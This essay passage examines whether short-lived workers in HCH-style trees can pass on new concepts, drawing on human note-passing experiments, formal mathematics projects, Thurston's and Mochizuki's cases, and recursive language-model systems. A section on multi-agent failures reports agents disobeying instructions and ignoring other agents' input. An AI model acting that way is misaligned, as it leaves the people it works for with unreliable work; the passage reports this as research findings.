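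The tasks also differed. Anyone can learn a game's rules by pressing enough keys, so every player was likely to add something. With a mathematical puzzle, players may make no progress until one of them has the right idea, and a player who didn't have it within ten minutes could often pass on only a list of failed attempts.

Explanations can even do harm. In discussing their experiment, Goldhaber and Evans cited *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, a study in which people tried to get better at using a tool and could pass only limited information to the next person. People who received a theory of how the tool worked sometimes did worse. The researchers suspected that the theory made them stop experimenting too soon. So a worker who sends a definition may do better to include what she has tried and leave out her guess about why it works,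 at least until somebody has checked the guess.

The experiment closest to concept invention is by Thompson and colleagues (*Science*, 2022). They asked 3,450 people to sort a hidden sequence of numbers and pass on their methods over 12 generations. Participants rediscovered several known sorting algorithms. The best methods were complicated, and only a few people found them. These methods tended to survive in groups where learners could choose whom to learn from. Without that choice, they often died out, and people settled on methods that were easier to pass on but worked less well.

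A long chain of ancestors who repeat whatever is easiest to repeat risks the same problem, which arose here among people who had no wish to mislead anyone. It was fairly simple to fix, since learners only had to be able to pick a good source. A worker in a plain tree can't do this, because her parent chooses what she sees. Attaching a record of results to each definition in a glossary could give workers a similar choice, so that they could prefer a difficult method that had helped many others.

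The sorting experiment also gives some support to the idea that a tree can rely on a few lucky workers. Most participants didn't discover the best algorithms, and didn't have to. But a person can try a sorting method and see how well it works, and all the participants knew what it means for numbers to be in order.

### The forecast of 2018

None of these experiments came close to Yudkowsky's challenge, in which people who know only arithmetic have to invent Hessian-free optimization. Christiano wrote in the 2018 comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that there was a good chance people could learn, with moderate training, to break such a task into tiny pieces without becoming human transistors. If they could, he was optimistic that good demonstrations would follow within about one to two years.

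He didn't expect anybody to carry out the whole task. He thought a demonstration on a hard problem would take one of two forms. In the first, machine learning might do most of the small steps, although it wouldn't be strong enough for something like Hessian-free optimization until very late. In the second, people would work through part of the tree and leave the rest as stubs, which are subquestions that an ordinary person answers directly. A sceptic could then pick any suspicious stub and demand to see it worked out in detail. This is a sensible way for a small group to test an enormous tree, because the sceptic chooses the places where she expects it to fail.

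Two years later, another commenter asked whether the demonstrations had materialised, adding "I think not." Christiano replied that there had been reasonable progress on questions he considered easier than Hessian-free optimization but which raised basically the same problems. He was happy with the progress overall but admitted that it was "much slower than I had hoped". He had changed his mind mostly about people, institutions and how hard it is to get things done, and said that others should draw their own conclusions.

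His explanation is plausible for Ought's experiments, which ran for a few dozen hours with volunteers who were still learning the method. Relay's 281 turns are also very few compared with a ten-level tree, so its failures are weak evidence about what such a tree could do. But the forecast was about demonstrations a small group could give, and stubs were supposed to make the size of the tree unimportant. A supporter of factored cognition in 2018 should have expected more by 2020 than four solved puzzles and a moderately reliable way to judge claims about film reviews.

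Christiano also said that sufficient progress on a set of even easier physics problems would satisfy the spirit of his original remark. That same year, he and Barnes ran into obfuscated arguments on physics questions. Christiano invited the commenter to come back a year later and, if even the easy cases looked no better, to count that as further evidence against him.

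## Has a written definition been enough for other mathematicians to build on?

Most participants in the note-passing experiments worked with ideas that a stranger could learn in minutes. Mathematicians pass on much harder ideas, but they also train for years, can spend months on a text, and can usually write to its author. Three well-documented cases from mathematics had very different outcomes.

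### Filling holes in someone else's proof

In late 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help checking a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. He thought it might be his most important so far. While looking for the proof, he had been "essentially unable to keep all the objects in my 'RAM'", and he expected readers to have the same trouble. About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists set out to write the proof in Lean, in a project called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, and finished on July 14, 2022. *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (Commelin and Topaz, 2023), written by the project's leaders, describes how they divided the work.

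The theorem belongs to a new system of concepts. Clausen and Scholze wanted to do algebra with objects that also have a notion of closeness, such as the real numbers, and the usual definitions handle this badly. For example, take two copies of the real numbers, one with ordinary closeness and one in which no two different numbers are ever close. Sending each number in the second copy to the same number in the first uses every number exactly once, so by the normal rules of algebra the two copies should be the same object, but they aren't. Clausen and Scholze replaced the usual spaces with "condensed sets". The commutative groups built from condensed sets form an abelian category, which means that they do obey the normal rules, a short list on which much of known algebra relies.

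Contributors could use this fact before anyone had proved it in Lean. A Lean user can write a statement with "sorry" in place of the proof, and Lean keeps track of what is missing. Once somebody had written "condensed abelian groups form an abelian category, sorry", everyone else could apply any theorem about abelian categories to them. Meanwhile, other contributors split the missing proof into smaller ones, roughly one for each rule on the list, and supplied those. This closely resembles Vaniver's tree of lemmas, which also starts with a person who already knows which lemmas she wants.

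A "sorry" can also stand in for a definition. To state the theorem, the team needed Ext, a standard tool that describes the ways of gluing two algebraic objects into a larger one. Before defining Ext, they could write down its name, its inputs and outputs, and a few facts it had to satisfy. Commelin and Topaz call such a list a specification. The separation between the specification and the details behind it is an abstraction boundary. A contributor who received only the specification had to work from it alone because the definition had not been written yet.

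That discipline helped when the team later had to redefine Ext to accept sequences of objects as well as single objects. Proofs that used only the listed facts could stay unchanged, and Lean would flag any that failed because they relied on details of the old definition.

A contributor could therefore fill a hole without remembering, or even understanding, the whole project. People could choose holes in their own field and ignore the rest. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told the Simons Foundation for *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that in this way of working, one mathematician "sets the architecture of the project" and people around the world "fill the holes".

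Lean also limits what passes from one contributor to another. Once it has checked a proof, it keeps only the fact that the proof is valid. Mathematicians writing ordinary papers often cite "the proof of Lemma 4", because the proof shows more than the lemma states. In Lean, somebody has to take the useful part out of the proof, name it, and define it separately. A parent in weak HCH who gets "no, dominoes can't cover the grid" without the colouring is also missing the useful part of the proof, but she can't see that there was anything useful to extract.

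### Who still had to see the whole

Some mathematical knowledge doesn't fit into a specification. Commelin and Topaz give the example of "connectivity reduction", which means proving a theorem about networks or similar objects by reducing it to the connected ones. The objects, the meaning of "connected" and the way the pieces join vary from case to case. Nobody can sensibly state the technique as one theorem, so a mathematician has to learn the strategy and adapt it.

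Lean also can't check whether a definition means what its name suggests. The theorem is that certain Ext groups are zero. Commelin and Topaz point out that malicious contributors could have defined Ext to be always zero, and Lean would then have accepted a worthless proof. Reading all the definitions is hardly practical, because the theorem depends on several thousand of them, mostly from Mathlib.

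The team instead supplied tests with known answers. The smallest interesting case of one test concerns two clocks with two hours each. There are exactly two ways to glue them together, either side by side as a pair or into a single clock with four hours. The evil definition would allow only one. Workers in a tree could run tests like this, but somebody has to know the answers in advance. That is easy for Ext, which mathematicians have used for decades, but harder for a concept the tree has just invented.

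Choosing the specifications also required a wider view of the proof, because a contributor filling one hole couldn't tell that another part would need Ext for whole sequences. The work was also less evenly shared than the number of contributors suggests. According to the student magazine Science Focus, Commelin did the vast majority of it during the first six months, and by then the team had confirmed the part of the proof that worried Scholze most.

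The contributors wrote many specifications and intermediate statements of their own, though Clausen and Scholze had supplied the condensed sets, the theorem and a written proof. The experiment is good evidence that people can work with a hard concept through its rules, but it gives little evidence about whether a group working this way could have found condensed sets.

### Two minutes or an hour

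The American geometer and Fields Medalist William Thurston thought that written mathematics leaves out much of what readers need. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, he compared ways of explaining a new result to people in the same subfield. It often takes minutes in conversation and an hour in a talk, while the paper runs to 15 or 20 pages and takes readers hours or days to understand. Two people in a room can draw, gesture and spend their time on whatever the listener doesn't follow, but a writer has to translate her ideas into symbols and logic, which each reader then has to translate back.

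A written definition of the derivative in calculus can leave out useful ways of thinking about it. Thurston listed several, including the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object, the best straight-line approximation, and what one sees by looking at the curve through stronger and stronger microscopes. He remembered learning each as something new and working to reconcile it with the others. But the differences between them start to disappear once they are turned into formal definitions. A worker who received one correct definition could calculate derivatives and still lack the picture she needed for her problem.

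Thurston had seen the consequences in his first subject, foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. As a young mathematician he quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one that settled which spaces have a foliation. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other not to work on foliations. People told him, as a compliment, that he was "killing the field". Graduate students stopped studying it, although he believed many interesting, approachable questions remained.

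He blamed this partly on his papers, which relied on background that readers of a young subject didn't share and that he hadn't explained. They also contained cryptic hints that baffled most readers, such as a remark that a certain quantity measures the "helical wobble" of a foliation. The other cause was that mathematicians want to understand things for themselves and get credit for theorems, and he seemed to be leaving them little chance to do either. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) similarly concludes from the story that mathematicians choose problems partly for the assurance of a "contact of minds" with an audience.

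Workers in a tree don't need credit and don't choose their problems, so the part of the story about motivation doesn't apply to them, but the part about unexplained background does.

With his next subject, three-dimensional manifolds, Thurston instead put most of his effort into explaining how he thought. These manifolds are spaces that look like ordinary space in any small enough region. He conjectured that they all have a certain geometric structure and proved it for a large class, and Grigori Perelman later proved the full conjecture by a different route. Thurston sent notes every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Many of them ran seminars on the notes, and they typically told him that the notes were beautiful but their seminar had just spent three weeks on the details of one section. He also wrote papers with substantive parts of the proof, but they got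 almost no response.

At a workshop at Bowdoin College in 1980, Thurston found that he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to follow. For other parts, the reverse was true. Many more parts should have taken two minutes, but nobody in the audience had the background to understand them in less than an hour. Years later, quite a number of mathematicians had a working understanding of the subject, and it was thriving. Thurston concluded that they had needed to learn his ways of thinking much more than they had needed his proof.

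This is Thurston's own account of his career, and he had a reason to tell it this way, because Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had recently criticised mathematicians who announce results without full proofs and had used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this background. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that Thurston had steered the discussion away from the key issues, including the goal of getting proofs into the written record.

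The notes also only partly support the case for conversation over writing, since most of the 1,200 subscribers can't have worked with Thurston in person. They had a text that tried to convey his thinking, colleagues to puzzle over it with, and several weeks. A tree could supply the text and the colleagues, but it could make up for the lack of weeks only if workers can break up one of those sections so that no single worker has to absorb it all.

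Thurston thought that writing could convey a lot if somebody found the right words. The word "manifold", for example, replaced a convoluted passage saying that the solutions of some equations could be given coordinates if at least one of ten determinants wasn't zero. He was sure that such names made insights much easier to communicate, though he wasn't sure they gave experts any new ones.

He also noticed that mathematicians could quote and use his theorem long before they understood the proof, because they trusted him and the experts he had talked to. A worker with a pointer to a checked proof can also use a theorem without understanding its proof, and needs less trust to do so. That is enough if she only has to apply the theorem to her own problem, but to find the next concept she probably needs more of the thinking behind it.

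He believed that even a successful subject tends to lose that thinking over time. A group that talks regularly can preserve its ideas for years, even though its papers mainly record the formal side. Newcomers read the papers more literally, and the formal side gradually comes to dominate. Younger mathematicians counteract this by rediscovering the insights. Every worker in a tree is a newcomer and has little chance of rediscovering anything in 15 minutes.

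### A theory that most specialists can't use

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, posted four papers with what he said was a proof of the abc conjecture. The conjecture is about whole numbers with no common factor for which a + b = c. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 3 + 125 = 128 these primes are 2, 3 and 5, so the product is 30, which is much smaller than 128. According to the conjecture this is rare. For any exponent greater than 1, even 1.001, only finitely many such sums have a c larger than the product raised to that exponent.

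The four papers set out a new theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), in more than 500 pages. They also build on at least 17 earlier papers by Mochizuki and his colleagues, so a reader starting from scratch has many more pages of definitions and proofs to work through. The number theorist Ivan Fesenko downloaded the papers at once and found them "impossible to understand", as he recalled in Scientific American's *Math Mystery*. Two years later, in a report quoted by Motherboard, Mochizuki wrote that every researcher in arithmetic geometry was "a complete novice" in the theory, apart from a handful of people already checking it.

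Readers did make progress. Kiran Kedlaya, another number theorist, said in Scientific American's *Bizarre Proof to Torment Mathematicians for Years to Come* that experts had slowly worked out a strategy in the proof and narrowed their attention to a few crucial passages. In March 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing one of these passages with Mochizuki. They left convinced that he had no proof and that small changes wouldn't fix the argument.

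A simplified version of the argument shows what they disagree about. Let h be a number, called a height, that measures the size of the objects in question. To prove the conjecture, Mochizuki needs to show that h can't be very large. He takes two copies of a number system and links them by raising numbers to the Nth power, which multiplies heights by N. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026), he describes his main result as showing that this multiplication leaves the height unchanged except for a small error. If Nh is at most h + E, where E is the error, then h is at most E/(N − 1). For instance, if N = 10 and E = 18, h can't be more than 2.

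The conclusion follows only if both heights are on the same scale. A screw can measure 30 in millimetres and 3 in centimetres, but this doesn't make 30 close to 3. Scholze and Stix argued that anyone who converts consistently between the copies loses the factor N, and that the inequality then puts no limit on the size of h. Mochizuki replied that they had merged copies that his argument has to keep separate. He later wrote a 65-page manuscript about the difference between "and" and "or" in the theory. In his view, the two copies share certain data at the same time, and merging them loses that "and". The mathematical physicist Peter Woit, who has followed the dispute on his blog for years, doubted in *ABC is Still a Conjecture* that the manuscript would persuade anyone that Scholze was wrong.

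A journal accepted the four papers in 2020, but Mochizuki is its editor in chief, as Yirka noted in *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published* (2020). A few specialists build on the theory, for example in *The inter-universal Teichmüller theory and new Diophantine results over the rational numbers* (2025). Kirti Joshi, who isn't part of Mochizuki's circle, tried to prove the abc conjecture with his own version of the theory. According to Woit's *A Report From Mochizuki*, Mochizuki wrote that Joshi's papers had no meaningful mathematical content, and Scholze identified where he thought the proof went wrong.

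#### The attempt to put it into Lean

In March 2026 a group of mathematicians announced Project LANA, which aims to find out whether the proof works by writing the theory in Lean. According to ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification of IUT* (2026), the core members include Commelin, Topaz, Kedlaya, and Yuichiro Hoshi, who works at Mochizuki's institute and collaborates with him. Before the announcement, the group had spent more than a year on workshops and retreats in four countries.

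Their interim report in July 2026 left the question open. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many members still couldn't see how Corollary 3.12 in the third paper follows from Theorem 3.11, the step Scholze and Stix had objected to. Mochizuki treats two calculations there as "tautologically equivalent", and the group found no clear explanation why. It wouldn't say whether this was a mistake in the proof or a limit of its own understanding. Woit, less cautious, concluded in *Various and Sundry* that the group had identified a precise gap.

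Mochizuki also wants a Lean version, mainly as a way to communicate. He says mathematicians won't spend years studying the theory until they have some confidence in it, but they need those years of study to gain that confidence. He also says that his group has written Lean code for the last part of the disputed step, and that Lean experts with only a superficial knowledge of IUT were able to follow the logic from it. To write the code, his group split the step in two at a new intermediate statement, "Theorem 3.11.5", which is not in the original papers. In April 2026 the code was still a skeleton that he considered unfit for release. He added that the code is useful for communication only if the reader already understands the basic set-up.

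### Expert readers and 15-minute workers

The people who filled holes in the Liquid Tensor Experiment had advantages that a tree's workers lack. An algebraist has used the phrase "abelian category" for years. Someone who has never met it may need a university course before she can fill even a small hole, which would leave her no minutes in the toy model of reading time. The contributors could also discuss problems with one another and with the leaders. Their success would be better evidence about HCH if they had started without the vocabulary and exchanged only specifications. An Anthropic model has since come closer to working from written text alone, by formalising Fermat's Last Theorem along the lines of a 1995 exposition, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026).

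Failure by experts ought to count for more. If Mochizuki's proof is correct, Project LANA is evidence against HCH. Its members include a close colleague of Mochizuki's and people who had already formalised one of the hardest proofs in modern mathematics, yet after more than a year many of them still couldn't follow one of the proof's steps. A worker with 15 minutes and a page of notes would have little hope of following it, and it is hard to see why a billion such workers would do better.

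But if the step doesn't follow, no reader could have derived it from the definitions, and the failure isn't evidence about whether written definitions are enough. This seems more likely, because Scholze and Stix got stuck at the same place eight years before Project LANA did, and nobody has since explained the step in a way that satisfies most specialists. The case is therefore weak evidence that a tree can't pass on a sound concept.

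This case is more troubling for a tree that has to check concepts. Specialists took almost six years to reach a precise public objection, and the two sides still disagree about it. They also disagree about whether two things in different places are the same, so workers who each inspected one definition might approve them all. Two branches of the puzzle tree made a similar mistake when they coloured the top-left corner differently. Lean would force somebody to write down which copy of the number system each statement is about, which would expose the problem. But that person must first understand the theory well enough to know what each statement is supposed to mean, which Project LANA has found hard.

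Thurston's papers on foliations may be the most useful example of failure, because his theorems were correct and his readers were trained mathematicians. The readers lacked background that he had built up alone and no longer noticed. HCH partly avoids this problem because its workers are copies of one person and start with the same background. A tree of topologists would understand the topologists' parts of Thurston's proof in two minutes each, but a part that took them an hour would be too long for any single 15-minute worker.

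Short lifetimes even help here. A worker who has thought about an idea for only 15 minutes has little background that her reader lacks, so there is little she could forget to explain. A powerful node that had studied geometry for ten years would be in Thurston's position, and would have to work out which of its habits of thought a fresh worker doesn't have.

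## Do language models with short contexts pass on what they work out?

Each new run of a language model is a newcomer in Thurston's sense. It has what the model learned in training and the text in its context, which is all it can read at once, but it has no memory of earlier runs. The context limits what a run can do in the same way that a lifetime limits what a worker can do. Runs of one model are copies of one another, so a program that lets them exchange questions and answers is about as close to an HCH tree as anyone can build. Several groups have built such programs, and the messages can be examined.

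### Summaries, pointers and answers

In an early example from OpenAI, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a novel and then to summarise the summaries until one covered the whole book. People could judge the model's work quickly without having read the book. For about 5% of books, the final summary was as good as one written by a person. Only summaries moved up this tree, so a pattern that emerged over many chapters could reach the final summary only if the lower summaries happened to keep the clues.

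Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, gave a model something like the pointers of strong HCH. The input is stored outside the model as a variable in a programming environment. The top run of the model receives only basic information about it, such as its length and first few words. That run writes short programs that search the text, cut it into pieces and send the pieces to other runs with a question. The programs store the replies in further variables, and the top run receives only the beginning of anything they print.

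This helped most with questions that depend on nearly every pair of entries in a list. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on such questions when it read the list directly, even though the list fitted easily into its context. The recursive version scored 58 with one level of runs below the top and 76 with three. On questions about collections of 6 to 11 million tokens (roughly, words), which were too long for GPT-5 to read, the recursive version with one level got 91% right.

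Deeper trees didn't help every model. Qwen3-Coder scored 23 on the pair questions with one level and 21 with three. It often wrote faulty code, and extra levels gave it more chances to do so. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with two other models and found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls and badly formatted answers.

It is fairly obvious how to divide a long list. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab also tested GPT-5.2 on difficult problems made of many subproblems that depend on one another. In one version, they gave it hints about how to break the problems down. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved.

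| | All | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Recursive | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the recursive version did far better than a single run in logic and chess, and far worse in mathematics and computer science. With hints from the researchers on how to split the problems, it did better in every subject. Similarly, a hand-written algorithm split the problems in the toy experiments by Christiano and colleagues. Letting a model call other runs can apparently worsen its results when it can't choose useful questions to give them.

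A call may also return very little. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that open a separate context for a subproblem, solve it there and return only the answer. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines the same arrangement mathematically. This arrangement is weak HCH, and it has the same risk that a useful idea never leaves the context where it was worked out.

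### A million moves with one strategy

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided a task about as finely as possible. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). For each move, MAKER started new runs of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each run received the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the positions of the disks, and returned the next move and the new positions.

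Even rare mistakes would ruin such a long task. A model that gets 999 moves in 1,000 right has a 37% chance of making 1,000 moves without a mistake, and practically no chance of making a million. MAKER therefore collects answers for each move until one is ahead of every other by k votes. If each run is right with probability p, and all the wrong runs agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability

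p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If p is 0.999 and k is 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, so a run of a million moves will be free of errors about 99.9% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues set k to 3, threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, and completed the puzzle without an error.

The runs passed on only moves and disk positions. The researchers had put the strategy into every prompt, and no run added to it. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish "insights", such as ideas and plans, from "execution", and they designed the experiment to isolate execution. The result is good evidence that short-lived workers can reliably carry out a long calculation, such as the million additions needed to find f21(10), but not that they can share a concept. In a preliminary experiment, the runs also proposed and voted on ways to split a task, with promising results on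 multiplying long numbers, though people have known good ways to split multiplication for centuries.

Voting could work against new ideas, because it favours the answer most runs give. If 40% of runs give the right answer and the rest agree on a wrong one, the right answer has a 23% chance of winning when the winner needs a lead of 3 votes (k = 3), and less than 2% when it needs a lead of 10. *LEAD* (2026) found a related problem in a puzzle about jumping checkers, where a few moves are much harder than the others. Voting on single moves wasn't enough, but letting the model look further ahead helped. If one worker in a million thinks of colouring the grid, that idea will lose any vote on what to do next. A tree would need to test unusual suggestions separately and vote only on steps that most workers can get right.

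### Lemmas that other runs can use

Theorem provers come closer to sharing concepts, because one run can save a result for later runs, and researchers can count how often those runs use it.

*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that closely resembles Vaniver's tree of lemmas. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first tries to prove a theorem directly. If it fails, it writes a proof that relies on unproved lemmas. Lean checks that the theorem follows from the lemmas, and the system then tries to prove each lemma in the same way. All the branches share one graph of lemmas, so a branch can use lemmas that another has stated or proved. The model can also add a lemma that it doesn't need yet but might help later.

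Kung and colleagues compared this with a plain tree that was identical except that its branches didn't share lemmas. The plain tree solved 22 of 30 easier olympiad-style problems and 12 of 30 harder ones, and sharing raised those scores to 25 and 17. These are small numbers, but they measure quite directly what a tree loses when messages travel only up and down. Sharing made no difference on the harder combinatorics problems, where both versions solved two of eight, perhaps because no branch had thought of anything worth sharing.

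LEAP also ran into the problem that Kennaway raised about HCH, where workers pass on a question unchanged. In one case, the model unfolded the definitions in a statement to get a lemma, then folded them back up and proposed the original statement as something new to prove. Lean accepted this because a statement follows from itself. LEAP normally has a language model review whether the proposed lemmas make the problem easier. The system proved one especially hard theorem in two attempts with this review, but failed in eight attempts without it.

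#### Saved but not used again

LEAP's comparison concerns lemmas for a single theorem, while other systems, such as LEGO-Prover, keep lemmas for later theorems. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) checked LEGO-Prover's published logs and found that exactly one of its more than 20,000 stored lemmas appeared word for word in two solutions.

In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) then reran LEGO-Prover with newer models. Of 189 successful proofs by GPT-4o mini, 13 contained a stored lemma word for word, so the model could use a lemma it was given. But no lemma appeared word for word in a second proof. The researchers also looked for proofs that borrowed parts of a lemma, and again found that lemmas helped with one problem but not with others.

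LEGO-Prover had still seemed to do better than a simpler system without a library. On a fifth of the test problems, using GPT-4o, it solved 29% and the simpler system solved 23%. But each of its attempts used about six times as much computation. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues limited both systems to the same amount of computation, LEGO-Prover solved 24%. With GPT-4o mini and the same limit, it solved 17.5% and the simpler system solved 36%. The original advantage probably came from the extra computation.

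DreamProver, the system that keeps a small library of general lemmas, does much better by these measures. Zhang and colleagues found that its proofs of new theorems used 58% of the stored lemmas on average, and that 71% of the successful proofs used at least one. With GPT-5.3-Codex, DreamProver solved 104 of 154 inequality problems with its library and 55 without it. Building the library took additional computation, but no more per training problem than approximately the amount DreamProver later used on each test problem.

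How DreamProver chose its lemmas made a large difference. Without repeated rounds of revising and pruning the library, it solved 76 problems. When the researchers also stopped it from grouping similar lemmas, the library became so large that useful lemmas were hard to find, and DreamProver solved 53 problems, slightly fewer than with no library. A library can easily fill up with results too specific to reuse, which seems to have happened to LEGO-Prover.

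The benefit can also be modest. In *CircuitProver* (2026), which proves properties of computer hardware, a library of lemmas raised the number of completed tasks from 60 to all 63. When the model had no other guidance about hardware proofs, the library raised it from 58 to 63.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a computer, can store instructions as well as lemmas. *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) traces this idea to Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft and saved programs for things it had learned to do. Many agents now use "skills", folders of written instructions that sometimes include code and worked examples. An agent opens a skill when it seems relevant to the task, so a skill works much like a glossary entry reached through a pointer.

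In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested skills on 87 realistic tasks with 18 combinations of models and the software that runs them. Skills from human experts raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. The researchers also had three of the combinations write their own skills and then do the tasks with only those. Their success rates were 8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills, whereas the experts' skills had raised them by 18 to 25 points.

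The agents' records suggest several reasons for this. Sometimes the agent solving the task never found the skill. Writing the skills also took effort away from the task, and some skills contained confidently stated mistakes that the agent then followed. But this was a hard test of whether agents can pass on what they work out, because they wrote the skills before solving the tasks, so they had little new experience to record.

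*SkillRL* (2026) condenses agents' experience into a library of skills, which grew from 55 to 100 during training. Replacing the skills with raw records of earlier attempts lowered performance by up to 25%. A full record may contain everything a successor needs and still be less useful than a short account of what mattered. The relay players who spent their whole turn reading ten pages of notes had a similar problem.

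### Notes written when the context is full

Agents also leave notes for themselves during a single long task. When the context is nearly full, many systems replace it with a summary, and the agent continues from that. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out that the agent and whatever writes the next summary then have no other record of the past. This is very similar to Ought's chain of short-lived workers.

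*You don't need long context* (2026) gives a simple example of how a model with a short context can fail to pass on information. An agent tosses a coin many times and may later have to report the result of any one toss. If its summaries have a fixed maximum length, it will eventually lose some of the results. A system can avoid this by keeping the full history outside the context and searching it when necessary. The paper found that agents can complete long tasks without their entire history in context.

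A useful concept might fit in a line, unlike a series of coin tosses, which has no pattern that would shorten it. But the summary still has to include that line. *CompactionRL* (2026) found that an agent's success depends on the quality of its summaries, and it trains agents to write them as part of the task. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) warns that summaries can also introduce new errors when the agent has the least room left to find and correct them.

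One way to reduce these errors could also remove new ideas. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a system that checks where each entry in a summary came from. It keeps information from the agent's surroundings, such as a program's output, or from earlier summaries it has already checked. It removes reasoning that lacks such support. This probably makes ordinary work more reliable. But black and white squares would not appear in any program's output, so the system might delete the colouring as unsupported reasoning.

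### When agents don't use what they receive

A message can contain everything the next agent needs and still have no effect. Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied how teams of language models fail. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), they sorted 1,642 records from seven systems into 14 types of failure, which they grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and checking the result.

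*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives percentages for the same categories: 44% for design, 32% for misalignment between agents and 24% for checking. Clear cases of lost or ignored messages were uncommon. Agents wrongly restarted a conversation in 2.2% of cases and ignored another agent's input in 1.9%. In another 6.8%, they went ahead without asking about something unclear. Together these make up about 11%, but lost or misread messages could have caused a larger share of the failures. Agents disobeyed their instructions in 11.8% of cases, and some of them may have misunderstood those instructions.

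Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone wouldn't prevent all these failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes them as saying that even organisations of sophisticated people can fail badly if their structure is flawed.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. In 95% of 3,211 failed debates, the agents did not recover from a mistake, often after they had seen a correction or useful evidence. Mistakes in reasoning were about as common in successful debates as in failed ones. The largest difference was that agents stuck to a wrong framing of the problem in 60% of failed debates, compared with 8% of successful ones. This is discouraging for a tree that has to share concepts, because a new concept often helps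 by giving people a new way to frame a problem.

Teams of seven agents failed about as often as teams of three, and they were more likely to suppress a correct answer that only a minority gave. Single-model teams had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more trouble recovering from mistakes, perhaps because their agents shared blind spots. HCH workers could have the same strengths and weaknesses as single-model teams. Letting agents look up evidence helped most, cutting the failure rate from 75% to 36% on questions that combine several facts. All the agents were open models, some very small, so stronger models may be better at accepting corrections.

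A misunderstood definition could also do more damage in a taller tree. *OrchestraBench* (2026) measured how far errors spread through chains of Claude agents. Errors of meaning had an average spread of 0.93 in chains of three agents and 4.67 in chains of seven. Tool faults didn't spread, probably because they are easier to notice.

### Reminding a model of what it already knows

Unlike Christiano's one-day workers, language models are trained on a large part of what people have written. A short message may work only because it cues a concept the model learned in training.

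DreamProver's library shows how useful this can be. It includes Schur's inequality, Fermat's little theorem and the fact that there are infinitely many primes. GPT-5.3-Codex had almost certainly encountered all of these, yet it solved nearly twice as many inequality problems when given the inequality library. The library mostly supplied cues about which familiar facts to try, along with Lean proofs of them, so the model didn't have to prove them again.

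A reminder can be short. If a sender and a receiver both know the same million concepts, 20 bits are enough to pick out any one of them, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Even Christiano's "low-bandwidth" workers could receive such a message. "Think of gravity as curved spacetime" would be a very helpful hint for a model that has read hundreds of physics textbooks, but almost useless to a worker who has never learned calculus. A team of models could therefore write an excellent textbook on general relativity using tiny messages, but this would be little evidence that workers without calculus could do the same.

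Tasks that models have seen less often in training are better evidence. Li and colleagues found that skills raised the success rate most in natural science (by 29 percentage points) and least in mathematics and operations research (by 10). They suggest that skills help more when a task needs specialised procedures that are rare in training data. If so, models can learn something from a written page that they couldn't easily have recalled, though human experts wrote the pages in this study.

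DreamProver's results on machine learning theory come closer to models teaching one another. The problems use axioms and theorems that aren't in Mathlib. DreamProver solved 95 of 122 hard problems with GPT-5.3-Codex, while the model on its own solved 59 with the relevant axioms and theorems in its prompt. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the numbers were 85 and 25. But DreamProver also splits hard theorems into parts, which the models on their own didn't do, so the gains can't all be attributed to its library. The models were also already familiar with the field, which covers subjects such as optimisation.

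The experiment with made-up species of flowers and bugs suggests a cleaner test. One run could study an invented system whose rules have no familiar name, then write a page about it. A fresh run would solve new problems using only that page, while control runs would try the same problems with either nothing or only the concept's name. Another version could give a familiar word a new meaning. For example, the page could define a "prime" as a number with exactly three divisors. If a run then lists 4, 9 and 25 instead of 2, 3 and 5, it is using the page's definition rather than the one from its training.

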